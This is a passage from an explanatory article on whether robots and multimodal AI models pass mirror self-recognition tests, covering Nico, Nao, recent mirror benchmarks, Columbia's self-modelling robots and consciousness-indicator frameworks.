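Infants know their bodies before they can reflect on themselves, but this order does not show that reflection grows out of bodily knowledge. Most babies also crawl before they talk, and talking is not an advanced form of crawling. Hart would need evidence that a body model contributes to later kinds of self-awareness, which the mirror experiment was not designed to provide.

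The sides also disagree about whether success counts when engineers have built a robot to succeed. One contributor to the LessWrong discussion saw little difference between Nico and a robot programmed to announce that it is aware. Another replied that it depended on the algorithm. If the robot moved about, noticed that the image moved with it, concluded that it was seeing a reflection and then spotted a change in itself, it would have a self-model in a meaningful sense. If it simply assumed that it was looking at itself, the result would matter less. The first contributor largely conceded the point.

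By this standard, the 2007 experiment did better than the 2012 one in one respect, because only the earlier program identified the reflection as Nico's without being told.

Animal researchers have a similar dispute. Some object to experiments that use rewards to train monkeys to pass the mirror test, and Hoffmann and colleagues explain that a trained subject may learn to touch the mark without recognising itself or noticing something new. They also judged most of the robot work to be "largely engineered". Hart's emphasis on learning partly answers this objection, since it excludes a program whose self-description was written in by its author, but it still allows a system like Hart and Scassellati's, whose designers chose what it would learn and supplied the form of the answer.

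The last disagreement is about subjective experience. Neisser assigned the privacy of conscious experience to a separate kind of self, which Pointeau and Dominey left out of their review of what robots had achieved. Tony Durham, a reader who commented on the New Scientist article, wrote that programming a robot to recognise itself was neat but did not mean that the robot had woken up to a world of subjective experience. Hart did not claim that it had. Goswami's staircase example and Gizmodo's demand for introspection both concern an inner life, and measuring where Nico placed its hand could not show whether the robot had one.

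## What later robots and AI models show about the disagreement

In 2020, Hoffmann and colleagues put a Nao, a small commercial humanoid robot, in front of a mirror and stuck coloured notes on its face, and the robot reached for them. The experiment is relevant to the dispute over engineered passes because they specified which steps of the mark test the robot had learned and which they had supplied.

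### A pass with some steps supplied

Nao learned what its face looked like. The researchers trained a neural network on 800 images of the robot's reflection until it could predict the picture of the face from the angles of the head. Subtracting the prediction from the camera image leaves whatever the network did not expect, which should include a mark. It also leaves errors around the eyes and the edge of the face, which the network never predicted well. The program therefore compared each pixel's error with the usual error at that spot:

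score = (current error − usual error) / variance of the error

Suppose a cheek pixel is usually wrong by 2 grey levels, with a variance of 4, and an eye pixel by 20, with a variance of 100. If both are now wrong by 40, the cheek pixel scores 9.5 and the eye pixel 0.2. The program took the most prominent high-scoring patch as the mark. When the researchers left out the variance, many parts of the face stood out and the program could not isolate the mark properly.

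The robot had much more help with the other steps. The program assumed that the face in the mirror was Nao's. For the reach, the researchers moved the robot's head and arm by hand until the arm came close to marks in different places, and a second network learned which joint angles matched each position in the camera image. This network used no mirror geometry, and the robot stood at a fixed distance from the glass, so a different arrangement would probably have needed new examples.

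| Step | Nico, 2007 | Nico, 2012 | Nao, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise the reflection as itself | Learned from timing | Supplied by a marker | Assumed |
| Know its usual appearance | Absent | Absent | Learned |
| Notice the mark | Absent | Absent | Computed from the learned face |
| Relate the mirror to positions in space | Absent | Worked out from the learned arm model | Bypassed |
| Reach for the mark | Absent | Absent | Taught with hand-guided examples |

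Hoffmann and colleagues described the result as a pass that involved "side-stepping some of the components". They showed example trials but gave no success rate for the reach. They judged most of the earlier robot work they listed, which included Hart's thesis, to be "largely engineered", but did not single out the thesis. "Largely engineered" fits the marker on Nico's hand better than it fits the way Nico found the mirror's viewpoint.

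Nao's pass is weak evidence of self-recognition because of its starting assumption. If an identical Nao with a note on its face stood behind clear glass with its head at the same angle, the program should make the first robot reach for its own face. Gallup's control for itching would not reveal this error, since the robot would still reach only when it saw a mark.

### AI models that nobody built for the test

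A general-purpose AI model that passed would be harder to dismiss as engineered, since its makers did not design it around mirrors. Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *MirrorBench*, gave 18 models that accept both images and text control of a simulated hand. The hand could move in six directions, and the model had to bring it to a mark on a body facing a mirror. The scene stayed the same at all four levels of difficulty, but the instructions revealed less each time:

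- Level 0 disclosed the mirror and gave a pattern of reasoning to follow.
- Level 1 disclosed the mirror only.
- Level 2 did not mention the mirror.
- Level 3 also left out that the mark was on the model's own body.

Human participants succeeded every time, while the best model overall, Claude Sonnet 4.5, succeeded in 17 per cent of trials. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the mark in half of its trials at level 0 and in 9 per cent at level 1. At levels 2 and 3 nearly every model scored at or close to zero, and some kept steering towards the reflected body. None of the models was newer than 2025, so the scores are a poor guide to what the best models could do by the end of 2026.

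Even so, the collapse at level 2 shows how much it can help to be told that a mirror is there, and Nico was given that information in 2012.

Newer models did better on a different task. In *MIRROR on the Wall* (2026), Ziliotto, Beneduce and colleagues gave eight models a first-person view from a simulated body whose colour they could not see directly. The room contained an unlabelled mirror and several coloured cubes, and the model had to go to the cube that matched its body. In other versions, the researchers removed the mirror, gave the model a false statement about its colour, added other agents, or partly blocked the reflection. When the reflection was partly blocked, the model named its colour instead of choosing a cube. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for four of the models.

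| Condition | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Qwen 3.6 Plus | GPT 5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror | 91 | 71 | 52 | 43 |
| No mirror | 52 | 14 | 19 | 38 |
| Mirror and false statement | 14 | 43 | 52 | 38 |
| Mirror and other agents | 67 | 67 | 38 | 71 |
| Mirror partly blocked | 48 | 14 | 24 | 19 |

Claude scored 91 per cent with the mirror, which is less impressive given that it scored 52 per cent in a room where nothing revealed the answer. It must have reached 52 per cent by guessing or using some unintended clue, and either could also have contributed to its score with the mirror. The mirror added 39 points to Claude's score and 57 to Qwen's, so Qwen provides the clearer evidence of using a reflection, despite its lower score.

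What the models wrote about themselves did not reliably reflect what they had seen. Without a mirror, Claude still committed to a body colour in every run. When given both a mirror and a false statement, it had the mirror in view before deciding in every run but chose the right cube in only 14 per cent of them.

Ziliotto and colleagues tested whether a model could use a reflection to guide its actions, and did not treat success as evidence of self-awareness in the philosophical sense. They also acknowledged that the models might rely on what they had learned about mirrors in training. The objection about engineering therefore still applies, but in a different form. Nobody programmed these models to pass, but a model trained on the large amount of writing about mirrors starts with knowledge that Gallup's chimpanzees had to acquire by looking in one.

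### Finding real objects near a mirror

Liu and colleagues, who cite Hart and Scassellati's mirror work, ran a test closer to that work's practical purpose. Their benchmark, RoboDojo-Mirror (November 2026), measures whether mirrors disrupt robot policies, the programs that turn camera images and instructions into movements. They ran five policies on eight simulated tasks, including stacking blocks and folding clothes. Four of the policies were robot-control models, and the fifth was GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose OpenAI model. GPT-6 Astra chose where the robot's hands should go, and a conventional planner calculated the joint movements.

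| Policy | No mirror | One mirror | Two mirrors | Mirrored tabletop | Average fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WALL-OSS | 67.5% | 21.7% | 15.0% | 25.0% | 46.9 points |
| VPP2 | 72.5% | 33.3% | 35.0% | 27.5% | 40.6 points |
| Awomo-0.5 | 60.8% | 15.8% | 6.7% | 10.0% | 50.0 points |
| Rex-M1 Preview | 66.7% | 15.8% | 10.0% | 4.2% | 56.7 points |
| GPT-6 Astra | 65.0% | 62.5% | 52.5% | 47.5% | 10.8 points |

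Astra made only 40 attempts in each condition, so its drop with one mirror was a single extra failure. The policies also had different limits on how long they could keep trying, so the table is better for comparing each policy's results with and without mirrors than for ranking the policies. Two other policies did worse near mirrors on a real robot arm. With one upright mirror, one policy's success rate fell from 77.5 to 52.5 per cent and the other's from 60 to 30 per cent.

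A mirror can obstruct a robot as well as show it a reflection. To separate the two effects, Liu and colleagues replaced the upright mirrors with matt panels of the same shape, but only in tests of WALL-OSS and Awomo-0.5. WALL-OSS failed with two mirrors but succeeded with the panels 25 times, and the reverse happened twice. For Awomo-0.5, the counts were 42 and 3. Between half and 88 per cent of the failures specific to mirrors occurred without the robot touching either surface, so collisions cannot explain them all.

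The same counts show that reflections caused less of the damage when there was only one mirror. In nine of 120 matched pairs, WALL-OSS failed only with the mirror, and in four it failed only with the plain panel. Working back from these counts, it succeeded about 26 per cent of the time with the panel, compared with 22 per cent with the mirror and 67.5 per cent with neither. Most of the drop therefore came from the presence of a panel, whether or not it was reflective. Reflections had a much larger effect when there were two mirrors, with which WALL-OSS succeeded 15 per cent of the time, compared with about 34 per cent with two plain panels. Astra had no panel control, so its losses cannot be divided in this way.

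Liu and colleagues also set up a task in which the mirror could be useful. They blocked the main camera's direct view of some blocks and cups but left their reflections visible, and asked the robot to cover the blocks with the cups and then uncover them in a set order. WALL-OSS and Awomo-0.5 never completed the task and touched a cup in at most 27 per cent of attempts. Astra touched a cup every time but completed the task in only 2 of 15 attempts. Telling the policies about the mirror did not consistently improve the results.

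This test shows little about whether Astra could use the mirror. The cameras on the robot's wrists could still see some of the objects directly, so Astra might have found the cups without the mirror. Astra had also completed the task in only two of five attempts with no mirror, which suggests that much of the difficulty did not come from the mirror.

None of these scores is directly comparable with Nico's average error of about three centimetres. Nico used a program designed for mirrors to locate an easily tracked marker from its reflection, and did not have to pick anything up. The newer policies had to complete whole tasks, usually with no information about the mirror and with the real objects in plain view, so the mirror was mostly a distraction. A fair comparison would measure how accurately both systems locate an unmarked object visible only by reflection.

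Astra's result shows that a system can work near a mirror without learning a model of its own body. The robot's designers had supplied its kinematics to the planner. But the benchmark did not test Hart's stronger point, which was about using a learned body model to interpret the reflection.

### Better models of the body

Lipson's group at Columbia has taken self-modelling much further than the work on Nico did. In Columbia Engineering's *A Robot Learns to Imagine Itself* (2022), a robot arm moved freely inside a ring of five cameras for about three hours. It learned how its motor actions changed the space it occupied, to within about 1 per cent of its workspace, which would be a centimetre in a workspace a metre across.

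Nico's kinematic model gave only the position of the hand. The Columbia model, described in *Full-Body Visual Self-Modeling of Robot Morphologies* (Chen, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2021), takes the joint angles and any point in space and gives the distance from that point to the robot's surface. By testing points all over a box, the robot can check whether any part of its arm would hit the box in a given pose. The hand's position alone is not enough for this, because the elbow may hit the box even when the hand is clear of it.

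The Columbia robot also started with less information about its body than Nico did. Nico's software already described an arm as a chain of rigid segments, whereas Chen and colleagues did not supply the shapes of their robot's parts or the placement of its joints. Their robot could detect damage, identify its type and update the model with a limited amount of new data, which is the kind of recovery Hart, in 2012, had hoped for.

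Nico's model included the relation between the arm and the robot's own cameras, which the Columbia model left out. Nico needed that relation to interpret what it saw in a mirror. The Columbia model was trained on data from cameras placed around the robot, and after training it took only joint angles as input. It could predict where the arm would be, but it did not represent the robot's own viewpoint, so it could not predict how the arm would look from there. It also modelled the whole body without picking out the hand, so Chen and colleagues trained extra layers to locate the end-effector.

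By 2025 the group needed only one ordinary camera. Columbia Engineering's *Robots Learn How to Move By Watching Themselves* describes three neural networks that inferred a robot's three-dimensional shape and movement from a short video and could detect a bent arm. The researchers called this "Kinematic Self-Awareness". The publicity picture shows a robot looking at itself in a mirror, but the preprint, *Teaching Robots to Build Simulations of Themselves* (2023), presents such a scene as an illustration of the concept. In the experiment, a camera filmed the robot as it moved. Like Nico in 2012, the robot did not have to determine whether the body it saw was its own.

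Lipson argues that an accurate self-model helps a robot, animal or person to function better and make better decisions. This is a good reason to build one, but it does not settle whether having one is a form of self-awareness. Lipson himself called the self-awareness in the 2022 study "trivial compared to that of humans".

If self-awareness grows as the body model improves, Columbia's robots should be more self-aware than those with the stick-figure models the group made in 2006. They do plan movements better and recover from more kinds of damage. The experiments did not test for any ability to reflect, so they cannot show whether better body models bring robots closer to it.

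*Understanding the Sense of Self through Robotics* (Prescott, Vogeley and Wykowska, 2024) describes a "minimal self" consisting of a sense of owning one's body and a sense of controlling one's actions. This largely matches Neisser's ecological self and does not require the ability to reflect on oneself. Prescott and colleagues think the minimal self need not be all or nothing, which supports Hart's view that a robot can have some of it. But they attribute a person's life story and understanding of other minds to further systems, including memory. On their account, a robot would need those systems too, even if it had a very good model of its body.

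### Would Nico count on a list of indicators?

Prescott and colleagues also discuss what the philosopher Thomas Metzinger and the neuroscientist Olaf Blanke call a weak first-person perspective. It requires a spatial frame of reference and a representation of the whole body, with a point of view that originates inside that representation. Blanke and Metzinger consider it necessary but not sufficient for subjective experience. Nico had a point of view from its own cameras but a model of only its arm, while Columbia's 2022 robot had a model of its whole body but no point of view within it. Neither robot seems to meet the condition in full, though one that combined the whole-body model with a point of view inside it might.

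Another approach is to list features that scientific theories associate with consciousness and check a system for them. In 2023 Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues published a list of 14, which *Agnosticism About Artificial Consciousness* (2024) reproduces. One, listed under embodiment, is that a system models how its outputs affect its inputs and uses the model in perception or control. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), this model is important, rather than a physical body, because it helps a system distinguish changes it caused from changes in the world.

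Nico has no known published assessment against the list, but on a plain reading it meets this indicator. Its self-model linked the arm's movements to what the cameras would see, and Nico used the model in perception when it worked out the mirror's viewpoint. The 2007 program arguably met the indicator too, though more crudely, because it had learned how running the motors changed the chance of seeing motion. Hart and Scassellati describe nothing in the 2012 system that would clearly meet the other indicators, such as a model of its own attention.

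Meeting one indicator should not count for much. *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026) explains that Butlin and colleagues recommend using their indicators to adjust one's confidence that a system is conscious, so meeting one does not establish that it is. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026) treats a similar indicator, mastery of the links between movement and sensation, as raising confidence without being necessary.

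A self-model, like a pass in the mark test, is weak evidence of consciousness if unconscious machines often have one too, and a factory arm that uses a camera to correct its movements may well count as having one. If nearly every conscious creature and half of all unconscious robots had a self-model, finding one in Nico would only about double the odds that it was conscious.

Even that small increase depends on computational functionalism, the view that performing the right computations is enough for consciousness. Chandaria and colleagues point out that Butlin and colleagues' list starts from this view. In Chandaria and colleagues' own illustrative assessments of current language models, the estimated probability of consciousness ranged from below 0.01 to roughly 0.8, depending on the theories favoured and the reading of the evidence. Someone who thinks that consciousness requires living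 tissue could accept everything Hart and Scassellati reported about Nico's self-model without counting any of it as evidence of experience.
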